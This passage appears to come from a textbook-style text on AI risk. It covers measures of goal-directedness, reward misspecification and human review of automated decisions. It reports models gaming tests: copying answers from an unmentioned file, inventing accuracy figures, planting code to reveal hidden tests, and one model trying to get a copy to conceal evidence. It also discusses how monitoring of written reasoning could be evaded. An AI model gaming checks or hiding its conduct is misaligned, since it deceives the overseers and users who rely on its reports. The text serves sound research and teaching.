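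MacDermott and colleagues criticise this account because it gives only a yes-or-no answer, and because that answer depends on which parts of the model the researcher has labelled as mechanisms. Changing the labels can change whether the same mouse counts as an agent. Their own measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, captures the degree to which assuming that a system pursues a given objective predicts its choices better than assuming that it chooses at random.

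### Scoring a mouse

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. Under the objective being tested, the outcome is worth +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

The calculation needs a prediction of how something that pursues this objective would behave. Assuming perfect pursuit would be too strict, because a mouse that errs once would then refute the hypothesis. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of competence. For each average score that a mouse could attain, they take the most random behaviour that attains it, so as to assume nothing about the mouse beyond its level of success. ("Maximum entropy" means "as random as possible".) With a single choice between two moves, this gives

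P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β),

where the exponents β and −β come from the values +1 and −1. The number β stands for competence. At β = 0 the mouse tosses a coin, and as β grows it becomes ever more certain to go to the cheese.

The next step is to choose the β that best predicts the real mouse. That is the β at which the formula gives 0.8, which is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. Then e^β is 2, e^−β is 0.5, and 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8.

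The quality of the prediction is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, when the prediction had given that move a probability of 0.8, and away from it 20% of the time, when the prediction had given that move 0.2. The average is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

A coin toss gives each move a probability of 0.5, whose logarithm is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If a mouse always goes to the cheese, the best prediction gives each move a probability of 1, whose logarithm is 0, so its goal-directedness is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for a mouse with two options.

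A mouse that succeeds four times out of five gets only 28% of the maximum score. This makes more sense if the score is read as a measure of evidence that the mouse is pursuing the cheese. If the mouse makes ten moves and eight are towards the cheese, the evidence favours pursuit over a coin toss by about 7 to 1. For the perfect mouse, which makes all ten moves towards the cheese, the ratio is 1,024 to 1.

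Now suppose a glass wall keeps the mouse from the cheese whichever way it goes. Both moves then have the same value, so the two exponentials in the formula are equal and the prediction is 0.5 for every β. Even if the mouse runs to the glass every time, the hypothesis that it is trying to eat the cheese predicts its moves no better than chance, so the score is zero. In general, if nothing a system does can affect an objective, all its possible policies do equally well on it, and the most random of them picks every action with equal probability. The same mouse may still score highly on a different objective, such as being close to cheese. A system can also affect an objective indirectly, so a risk-prediction model that only advises doctors won't necessarily score zero on patients' health.

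Two features of the measure call for care in interpreting it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its moves are just as far from random. And an objective that is easy to satisfy gives little evidence of pursuit. In a small simulated grid with a cliff, the score of optimal policies fell from 37.8 to 16.8 as the target grew from one square to three. When the researchers let a program search for whichever objective fitted best, the score hardly fell, since the policies consistently went to the nearest squares of the target. (The scores are much higher than the mouse's because they add up over many decisions.)

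The measure is also hard to use on real systems. It requires running various policies in the system's environment, the computation may be infeasible for large problems, and the score applies only to situations like those tested. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing a system under changed conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might distinguish its true goals from those that happen to fit its behaviour. Such a test would have shown that the CoinRun agent was not pursuing the coin, although its behaviour in the original levels looked fully directed towards it.

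### A thermostat, a chess engine and a language model

Orseau and colleagues report Dennett's view that a thermostat is the simplest artefact for which the intentional stance makes sense. "Switch on below 20°C" and "keep the room near 20°C" describe it about equally briefly and equally well. A thermostat that always picks the better of its two settings would score as highly per decision as the perfect mouse on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. Yet thermostats give their owners very little trouble, which suggests that goal-directedness alone does not make a system hard to predict or control. The trouble seems to start when a system has many possible ways to reach its goal, including some the observer cannot foresee.

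A chess engine has a known goal and a vast number of ways to pursue it. By the formal measures, its moves should be highly predictable from that goal, because the measures ignore the computation needed to find the best moves. Real observers have to do that computation, and in chess they can't, so the measures don't contradict what was said above about Kasparov. Observers could run a copy of the engine, but they would then be consulting it rather than predicting its moves from its goal.

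A superhuman chess engine's goal concerns only the game on the board. The engine will do nothing to stop someone from unplugging it, because it can only choose chess moves and nothing in its program represents the plug. This makes it easy to control even though its moves are unpredictable.

It isn't clear which goal to test for in a language model. Its basic training rewards it for predicting the next word, later training rewards it for answers that people or programs rate highly, and each user then gives it a task. One has to measure its goal-directedness towards some result in the world, such as a program passing its tests, because measuring it towards the text the model produces would be pointless. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system without randomness is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, since one can always invent an objective that rewards exactly those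 actions. The measurement also has to take the user's instruction into account, because the same model will pursue different results for different users.

A language model in use has a frozen policy in the sense that its parameters no longer change. But if a user tells it that a command now archives files instead of deleting them, it may well choose different commands. So it could plausibly pass Kenton and colleagues' test without retraining, at least for changes that somebody describes to it. The trained CoinRun policy had no comparable way to learn that the coin had moved.

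### How far language models use their abilities

A model that does badly at a task may lack the ability or may fail to apply it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

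where R is the model's average result, R₀ the result of acting at random and R* the result it would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the model's towers 17 cm and the best it was capable of 18 cm, its score would be 2/3. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 by making the most of them.

The hard part is finding R*. To estimate it, Everitt and colleagues used tasks that break down into parts, tested each part separately, and simulated what the model would achieve if it did every part as well within the whole task as on its own. The tasks used three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but the readings were noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In another, it knew the heights and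 had to divide the blocks into two towers of roughly equal height. In a third, it also had to build those towers, while the program replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of these difficulties, so the model again had to measure the blocks itself.

Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were tested in March and April 2025. None was clearly fully goal-directed on the two tasks that required measuring blocks, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the shortfall may be due to chance. All the models took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, remarked that it should probably take more measurements, went ahead without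 them and built a poor tower.

Models also underused their abilities in other ways. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a prescribed set of towers, but did no better than the other models when they also had to decide which towers to build. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on the measuring task, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed below its ability.

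It is less clear that the gap reflects a lack of goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues found that worse performance in long conversations was generally not the main reason for it, though they checked this only for the Gemini models. They also point out that developers may have trained models to keep answers short and finish promptly. If so, a model that measures each block once may be pursuing brevity effectively, and its low score would show only that it has goals besides the user's. The models tested are also old now, and the study left out reasoning models, which write out long deliberations before they act, because they often made up the environment's replies.

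The result gives forecasters reason not to assume that a system will do everything it can to reach its stated goal. But a low score isn't necessarily bad. Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical principles call for partial goal-directedness, since they allow making money, for example, but not by fraud.

### Looking for goals inside the model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) add evidence from a model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it runs. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, text maps of grids and had it move to a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged in size from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and in layout from open floors to dense mazes.

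The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. It always did so in open grids, but only 67% of the time in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This pattern is what one would expect from a system that pursues the goal with limited skill, and would be odd for one that had merely memorised certain layouts.

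But the model also moved towards keys it didn't need. When it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that it had learned during training to associate keys with progress in games. Someone who knew only the instruction would not have predicted these detours.

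The researchers studied what the model represented internally by training probes, which are small separate networks that predict a particular piece of information from the model's activations. The best probe identified what was in each square (wall, open floor, goal or the model's own position) with about 70% accuracy. On average, it placed the goal and the model within two squares of their true positions. The model therefore seems to have represented the layout of the grid approximately.

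This allowed a new test of goal-directedness, because a move that is wrong on the real grid may be right on the model's own inaccurate map. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves were right on the map recovered by the probe. Some of these matches must be coincidences, since one or two of the four possible moves are usually right on any map. The model's moves overall also fitted the real grid better than the recovered map (about 87% against 82.5%), presumably because the probe loses information. Still, the result suggests that a good part of the model's failures came from mistakes about where things were, and that counting wrong moves alone understates how goal-directed it was.

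Other probes tested for plans. From activations recorded after the model had reasoned about its move, they predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. From activations recorded before the reasoning, they predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The activations therefore contained some information about the model's later moves, but a monitor that relied on such probes would be wrong about most five-step plans.

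It is also uncertain whether the model uses the information that the probes find. When the researchers altered activations in a single layer, at the places in the text where the probes had read them, the model's choices didn't change. The model's choices changed only when the researchers altered all layers at once, and then only at certain other places in the text. Until someone shows that changing the represented goal reliably changes the behaviour, probes will offer useful hints about a system's goal but little control over it.

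### Systems without goals

If goals are so hard to identify, it might be better to build systems that have none. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that nobody yet knows how to set an agent's goals to avoid unwanted behaviour, and that the danger grows with the agent's abilities. Their alternative is a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions about it but does not act in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and the other would use them to estimate the probability that an answer is true or that an event will happen.

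Several features of the design are meant to keep goals out. The training objective is independent of the system's effects on the world, so an answer can score better only by fitting the data better. A prediction can help bring about its own result, as a published election forecast might, so the system can answer as if it did not exist or had no influence on the world. Bengio and colleagues also plan to use a training objective with a single best solution. They expect more computing power to bring the system closer to that solution, making it safer as well as more accurate. They contrast this with evidence that current models become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power.

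Such a system might not stay without goals once people put it to use. Suppose it can estimate the probability that a given command will fix a software fault. A short program could then propose a thousand commands, get an estimate for each and run the most promising one. The question-answering system would be unchanged, but the combination would be a capable coding agent. There would be a strong commercial incentive to write that program, because most customers want the fault fixed, not a list of probabilities. Bengio and colleagues accept that leading companies are now concentrating on agents, but they reply that science, at least, doesn't need them, because a system can use its predictions to design good experiments for people to carry out.

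Training might also bring goals back without anyone intending it. Human writing is full of people pursuing goals, and a model that learns to imitate it may pick up the goals along with the language. Bengio and colleagues share this worry about current models. They propose training the system to explain human behaviour instead, much as a biologist can explain the behaviour of wolves without hunting. But developers who later adjusted the system according to how much users liked its answers would be rewarding it for its effect on people, which the design is supposed to exclude. Bengio and colleagues treat the emergence of agency as a risk to be reduced, and their paper is a research plan, so it does not test whether the safeguards would work in a very capable system.

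The proposal seems more promising as a guardrail for agents that others build anyway. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if the probability exceeded a limit set by people. It would only have to judge the action's consequences, not predict which action the agent would choose, but judging is still difficult when the agent is more skilled than the guardrail. A guardrail without enough skill at Go could not have told AlphaGo's thirty-seventh move from a blunder. It would have blocked that winning move if the limit were strict, and let through similar-looking blunders if the limit were lax.

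## What optimisation does to an incomplete objective

In Go, a program can measure exactly what its designers want, because the rules determine who has won. Most tasks have no such measure, so designers use a proxy, something they can measure instead, such as clicks, test results or users' ratings. The proxy differs to some degree from what they want, which makes the objective misspecified. The difference may never show in a weak system, because most of what it can do to raise the proxy also helps with the real task. A stronger system is more likely to find ways to raise the proxy that don't help with the task, or that harm it, which is called reward hacking.

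### A boat that never finishes

In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats around a course. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for making progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that researchers trained to maximise those points, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

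The CoinRun agent did badly even though its reward was correct. The boat's reward was wrong, and the boat scored very well on it by circling. More practice would not have stopped the circling, because it was the better way to score.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn. Such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based", which roughly means that every position has a fixed value and the agent earns the change in value as it moves. A boat that gained five points by going forward would then lose five by coming back, so a full circle would earn nothing. That would have closed the loophole in the lagoon, but the designers would still have needed to specify a correct reward for the final outcome, which DeepMind notes can also be hard.

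### Choosing the best of many

The effect of harder optimisation is easiest to see in best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers to a question, a program scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one.

Suppose that each answer has a true value X, and that its score is X + Z, where Z is an error unrelated to quality. Let both be standard normal, so that they average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the error happens to favour it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for the average true value of an answer with score s, which in this case is

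E[X | score = s] = s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) = s/2.

The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 1.54 × √2 ≈ 2.18, half of which comes from quality and half from luck.

| Answers to choose from | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | Gap |
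|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

As the search widens, the score becomes a less accurate forecast of the chosen answer's quality. But the chosen answer keeps getting better, so harder optimisation is still worthwhile in this case.

That stops being true when large errors are common enough for the search to find them. Suppose one answer in 1,000 also has a feature that adds 10 points to its score but is unrelated to its quality. A set of ten answers will rarely include an answer with this feature, and the winner's true value still averages about 1.08. In a set of 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one answer has the feature, and such an answer will almost always win. Overall, the winner's average score rises to about 8.3, but its average true value falls to about 0.97, slightly worse than with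 ten answers.

Gao and colleagues found such a decline in language models. They worked with reward models, which developers train to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, a large reward model played the part of the humans, and its choices supplied the training data for smaller ones. When they optimised a language model against a small reward model, the large model's score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling it followed

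R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data and d measures how far selection has moved the answers away from those the model would otherwise give. (It is the square root of a standard measure called the KL divergence.) The curve peaks at d = α/2β. The formula for E[X | score = s] allows no such peak, so the errors of real reward models can't all be of the mild, independent kind in the table.

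The decline followed a regular curve. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's shape from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. If reward hacking always set in this smoothly, developers could measure its onset and stop optimising in time.

### Abrupt changes in behaviour

Earlier work on reinforcement learning is less reassuring. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine proxies for four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained agents of different sizes on each proxy, then tested them on the true objective. In five of the nine cases, larger agents did worse on the true objective. In four of those, the drop was sudden, as the agents switched to a different kind of behaviour.

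In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway among many human drivers. The true objective included short journeys, but the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller agents merged, which slowed the other cars a little, while larger ones stopped on the slip road and never merged. Suppose merging would slow all 20 cars to 25 metres per second. If one car stays stopped and the other 19 drive at 30, the average speed is 28.5, but the stopped car never completes its journey.

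The behaviour of the smaller agents gave no reason to expect this. Checking beforehand that the proxy usually agreed with the true objective would not have been a reliable safeguard either. The two were negatively correlated in the merging example, but Pan and colleagues also found reward hacking where the correlation was clearly positive. In some settings, longer training, finer control or more accurate observations had a similar effect to increasing the agent's size.

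Optimising four of the nine proxies did no such harm. In the Atari game, one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true objective was the game's score. Larger agents flew better and so did well on both, though some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane stationary. What counts as harm also depends on which true objective the researchers chose. In the insulin simulation, larger agents gave safer but more expensive treatment, which is a failure only for a patient who puts cost first.

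It isn't obvious how to reconcile these jumps with the smooth curves of Gao and colleagues, who also found that a language model with 6 billion parameters over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion. Their curves may be smooth because they average over many different answers, each with its own small flaws, whereas a traffic controller repeats one strategy everywhere. If so, coding agents could show either pattern, depending on whether they find many small loopholes or a single one that works in most tasks.

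### Language models that take shortcuts

By 2025, evaluators were finding reward hacking in commercial language models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) cites reports of it in OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet by the evaluation organisation METR. It also cites Anthropic's finding that a model that learns to hack rewards in coding tasks may then deceive people and attempt sabotage in some unrelated tests.

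Thaman gave 13 models tasks in data processing and programming that they could complete honestly but that also offered shortcuts. One task was to pick out certain entries from a large log file. In one run, o3 found a file that the instructions had not mentioned and copied the answers from it. Another task was to train a predictive model and report its accuracy. The automatic check tested only the form of the report, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero exploited this by inventing plausible figures and handing in an empty file as the model.

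The share of runs with such shortcuts ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It was only 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and basic training but had much less reinforcement learning afterwards. This suggests that reinforcement learning makes these shortcuts more common, though the two models' later training differed in other ways too.

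Thaman then made the tasks harder to do honestly, without changing the shortcuts. The rate of shortcut-taking rose for all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Chance could explain an increase as small as Sonnet's, but it is unlikely to explain increases in all 13 models. Avoiding shortcuts on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model will avoid them on hard ones, which are often the tasks people most want to delegate.

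Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, reports the same pattern in newer coding models. Nearly all of them tried to obtain the answer instead of deriving it, mostly on the hardest problems, although the answer was not available. The study used only 20 tasks, and its definition of cheating includes some searches that a programmer might make for innocent reasons. Gui argues that the models learned to do this in training environments where answers had leaked. This is plausible, but the study did not examine how the models were trained.

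### One model, three time horizons

Reward hacking also makes it harder to find out what a system can do. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In some runs, Sol used its intermediate submissions to plant code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

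The estimate depends almost entirely on how one scores those runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the lowest of the three estimates roughly level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, and the highest at nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of them robust. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. Estimates beyond that length would therefore be unreliable even if the model had never cheated.

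Each way of scoring the runs in which Sol cheated has its own bias. Counting them as failures probably understates Sol's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes measures how well Sol passes METR's tests, which is of little use to someone who wants working software.

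Suppose a company is considering Sol for a job that would take a programmer 80 hours. On the lowest estimate, Sol will probably fail. On the middle one, its chance of success is just under 50%, and on the highest it will probably succeed. To choose between these estimates, the company would have to know whether its own checks have loopholes, whether Sol would look for them, and whether anyone would notice. METR's cheating rate may not be a good guide to whether Sol would look for loopholes, because METR believes that such rates also depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks.

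METR did reach a broader judgement, that Sol's abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this did not change any of its conclusions.

### A wrong objective in a risk score

A misspecified objective can do great harm even in a system that makes no plans and takes no actions. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial risk score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The help was meant for patients with the greatest health needs, but the model predicted the cost of each patient's care in the coming year. Costs are easy to measure, and sicker patients' care usually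 costs more.

But Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as poverty, discrimination and lower trust in the health system as likely reasons. A model that predicted costs accurately was therefore bound to underestimate Black patients' needs, even though race was not an input. At the score where the hospital in the study automatically selected patients, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Giving equally sick patients an equal chance of selection would have raised the share of Black patients in the group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

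Better training on the same objective would have reproduced this error more faithfully, but it would not have led to a new strategy like circling in the lagoon, because the model could only score patients. It underrated the same kind of patient every time, so once the researchers had compared the scores with health records, they could predict whom it would underrate and by roughly how much. The manufacturer found the same bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced cost with an index that combined health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84% without any change to the learning method.

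Finding the error was much harder than repairing it. The usual check, comparing accuracy across groups, would not have revealed it, because the model predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues had access to the model's inputs, outputs and objective, which outsiders rarely get. Doctors who reviewed the scores did little to correct them. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

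### Closing the gap

One proposed remedy is to use better objectives. OpenAI suggested in 2016 that the boat could learn from human demonstrations or feedback instead of the game's points, since nearly everyone who plays CoastRunners tries to finish the race. Developers of language models later used human feedback on a large scale, but the reward models they train on it are also proxies.

Improving those proxies helps, but the returns diminish quickly. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more data gave better results and less over-optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that in a simplified model the achievable improvement grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and their experiments fit this closely. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would then increase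 the achievable improvement by only about 40%. They also conclude that developers should limit optimisation according to how much data they have, which seems more practical than waiting for a perfect reward model.

Training a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation in models trained this way. Correcting for answer length, a simple feature that such training tends to exaggerate, did not stop it and may have made it worse.

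For coding agents, the reward often comes from automatic tests, so the equivalent of a better reward model is a test that is harder to cheat. This remedy has the best results so far. When Thaman restricted the models' access to files and made the checks stricter, shortcuts fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, and the models completed about as many tasks as before. But designers can close only the loopholes they know about, and Thaman expects more capable models to find subtler ones. The models in Gui's study searched for answers even where there were none, so closing loopholes may stop models from cheating successfully but not from trying.

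Monitoring could catch some of what remains. Pan and colleagues tried to detect reward hacking by comparing an agent's actions with those of a trusted one, but every method did little better than chance, or worse, in at least one of five cases. The written reasoning of language models gives a monitor more information. In Thaman's tests, models openly justified the shortcut in their reasoning in 72% of cases, so a monitor that relied on this reasoning would have missed the other 28%.

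METR was reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught Sol misbehaving, and that OpenAI does not train its models against their written reasoning, since such training could teach them to hide their intentions. But METR would worry more if later models seemed to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to evade the monitoring. The incidents OpenAI reported already included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. A fall in detected cheating would therefore be good news only if there were an independent reason to trust the monitoring.

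Clearer instructions are the easiest remedy, and they probably work for much ordinary use. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, agents that had full instructions nearly always respected the stated constraints when they completed a task. Thaman's prompt contained no warning against shortcuts, so adding one might have lowered the rates there. But some of what METR counted as cheating broke the rules of the task, so stating a rule is not always enough. Developers also wouldn't think to forbid behaviour they hadn't foreseen, such as the boat circling in the lagoon.

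## Directness of impact: what changes when no person decides in between

An AI system that steers a boat in circles around a lagoon in a video game harms nobody. A similar flaw matters more when a system's choices take effect in the world, especially if no person reviews them first. Chan and colleagues call this lack of human review "directness of impact".

People decide how directly a model acts when they deploy it, so the same model can act much more directly in one setting than in another. The Epic sepsis score only advises staff, but a hospital could connect it to the pharmacy so that any score above the threshold automatically ordered antibiotics. The model's parameters and error rate would stay the same, but each false alarm would now order a drug for a patient without sepsis. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, give a similar example of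 a diagnostic agent that a doctor could use in a hospital or a patient could use through a consumer app. They suggest that more of the responsibility may fall on the doctor in the first case and on the app's developer in the second.

### From advice to action

The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* lists several ways governments use computers in official decisions. A system may help establish the facts, guide an official through the relevant law, recommend a decision, or make an interim or final one. Control also depends on what happens if the person responsible does nothing.

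| Arrangement | What the system does | If the person does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Supplies a fact, score or recommendation | Nothing happens | Sepsis score on a screen |
| Approval | Prepares a specific action and waits | Nothing happens | Claude Code under its default setting |
| Veto | Acts unless someone objects | The action goes ahead | Claude Code with automatic approval and a user watching |
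| No review | Acts before anyone could object | The action goes ahead | News recommender |

The damage a system can do also depends on how fast it acts, how many actions it takes and whether people can undo them. A news recommender acts without review, but one dull article does a reader little harm. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user living outside Japan who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Either a request for approval or a refundable ticket would have prevented the loss.

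### What a reviewer catches

Suppose a system makes N decisions, a share p of them are wrong, and each wrong decision does harm h. If a reviewer catches a share c of the errors, then

expected harm without review = N × p × h,

expected harm with review = N × p × (1 − c) × h.

Take a benefits office that makes 10,000 decisions, of which 2% are wrong at a cost of $500 each. Without review, the 200 errors cost $100,000. A reviewer who catches 70% of them leaves 60 errors, which cost $30,000. If each review costs $4, the total comes to $70,000 and review is worth paying for. But if the reviewer catches only 20%, the remaining errors and the reviews together cost $120,000, which is more than having no reviewer at all. The break-even point here is a catch rate of 40%. (This ignores correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly rejects, which would raise it.)

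Removing the reviewer usually also increases N, the number of decisions, because staff time no longer limits it. If the office now makes 50 times as many decisions, it can expect 10,000 errors costing $5 million, compared with $30,000 under the good reviewer. The loss of checking multiplies the harm by only about 3.3, while the extra volume multiplies it by 50.

Review can also reveal that a rule is wrong, even if the reviewer misses most errors. Suppose a faulty rule keeps producing the same kind of error, and the reviewer has an independent 10% chance of spotting each one. The chance of spotting at least one of the first 50 is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. The office can then correct the rule for all later cases if the reviewer can report the problem to someone with the power to fix it.

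### When predictions change the data

A system that affects the world may also affect the data its designers use to retrain it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. In the paper's main example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

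The usual theory assumes that a model's training cases and its future cases come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model, and write D(θ) for the cases that appear when people act on a model with parameters θ. Retraining then follows the rule

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ).

Each new model is the best one for the data that its predecessor helped to produce.

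Suppose the bank's model predicts a single number, the average loss in pounds on a certain kind of loan. The loss would be £10 if the bank predicted none. Each extra pound of predicted loss leads the bank to charge more interest, which raises the actual loss by e pounds. With squared error as the objective, the best prediction is the average loss in the latest data, so

new prediction = 10 + e × old prediction.

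| Times retrained | Prediction if e = 0.5 | Prediction if e = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 53.7 |
| 10 | 19.98 | 259.6 |

When e is 0.5, each change is half as large as the one before, and the prediction settles at 20, since 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. When e is 1.2, each change is 20% larger than the last, and the prediction grows without limit. A real bank can't lose more than it lends, but retraining would keep raising the prediction until it reached that limit.

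Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Retraining settles on a single model if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is the error function's minimum curvature, and β is the maximum rate at which its slope can change. In the bank example γ/β is 1, which is why 0.5 and 1.2 lead to such different results. Above the limit, retraining may also fail to settle in other ways. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, so the retrained model switches between 0 and 1 forever. A traffic forecast might behave a little like this if drivers crowded onto whichever road it predicted would be empty.

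Human decisions can weaken the feedback. If loan officers ignored the model in half of all cases, chosen at random, the average effect of a prediction would halve, from an e of 1.2 to 0.6, and the prediction would settle at 25. But if officers always followed the model, e would stay at 1.2, so putting a person between the prediction and the loan does not by itself remove the feedback.

A settled prediction can also be a bad one. At 20, the bank's forecast is exactly right, but borrowers default more often than if the bank had predicted no loss. Checking the forecast against the latest loans would not reveal this. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) states more generally that a stable predictor's optimality "cannot be refuted on the basis of the data that it induces". To discover the effect, the bank would have to charge similar borrowers different rates and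 compare the results.

Choosing the model with the lowest error after people have reacted to it can be worse still. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. For example, the chance of heads might be 70% if the model predicts 50%, and rise by 0.2 percentage points for each percentage point added to the prediction. Repeated retraining settles on a prediction of 75%, which is then the true chance. But a model that predicts about 83% has a lower average squared error (0.183 compared with 0.188), so designers who measured only that error would choose it, even though the true chance is then only 77%. Its error is lower because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the false forecast adds.

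Designers often want a lower final error, and retraining may not deliver it. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which the stable model is arbitrarily far from the best one, and one in which retraining leads to the worst model. A survey, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), describes methods that make retraining more stable, such as penalties that prevent large jumps between one model and the next. Limiting the size of each change doesn't stabilise every kind of feedback, however. If the bank moved only halfway to each new prediction, an overreaction with e = −1.2 would settle, but with e = 1.2 the prediction would still grow without limit, though more slowly.

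### Sending the police where they have already been

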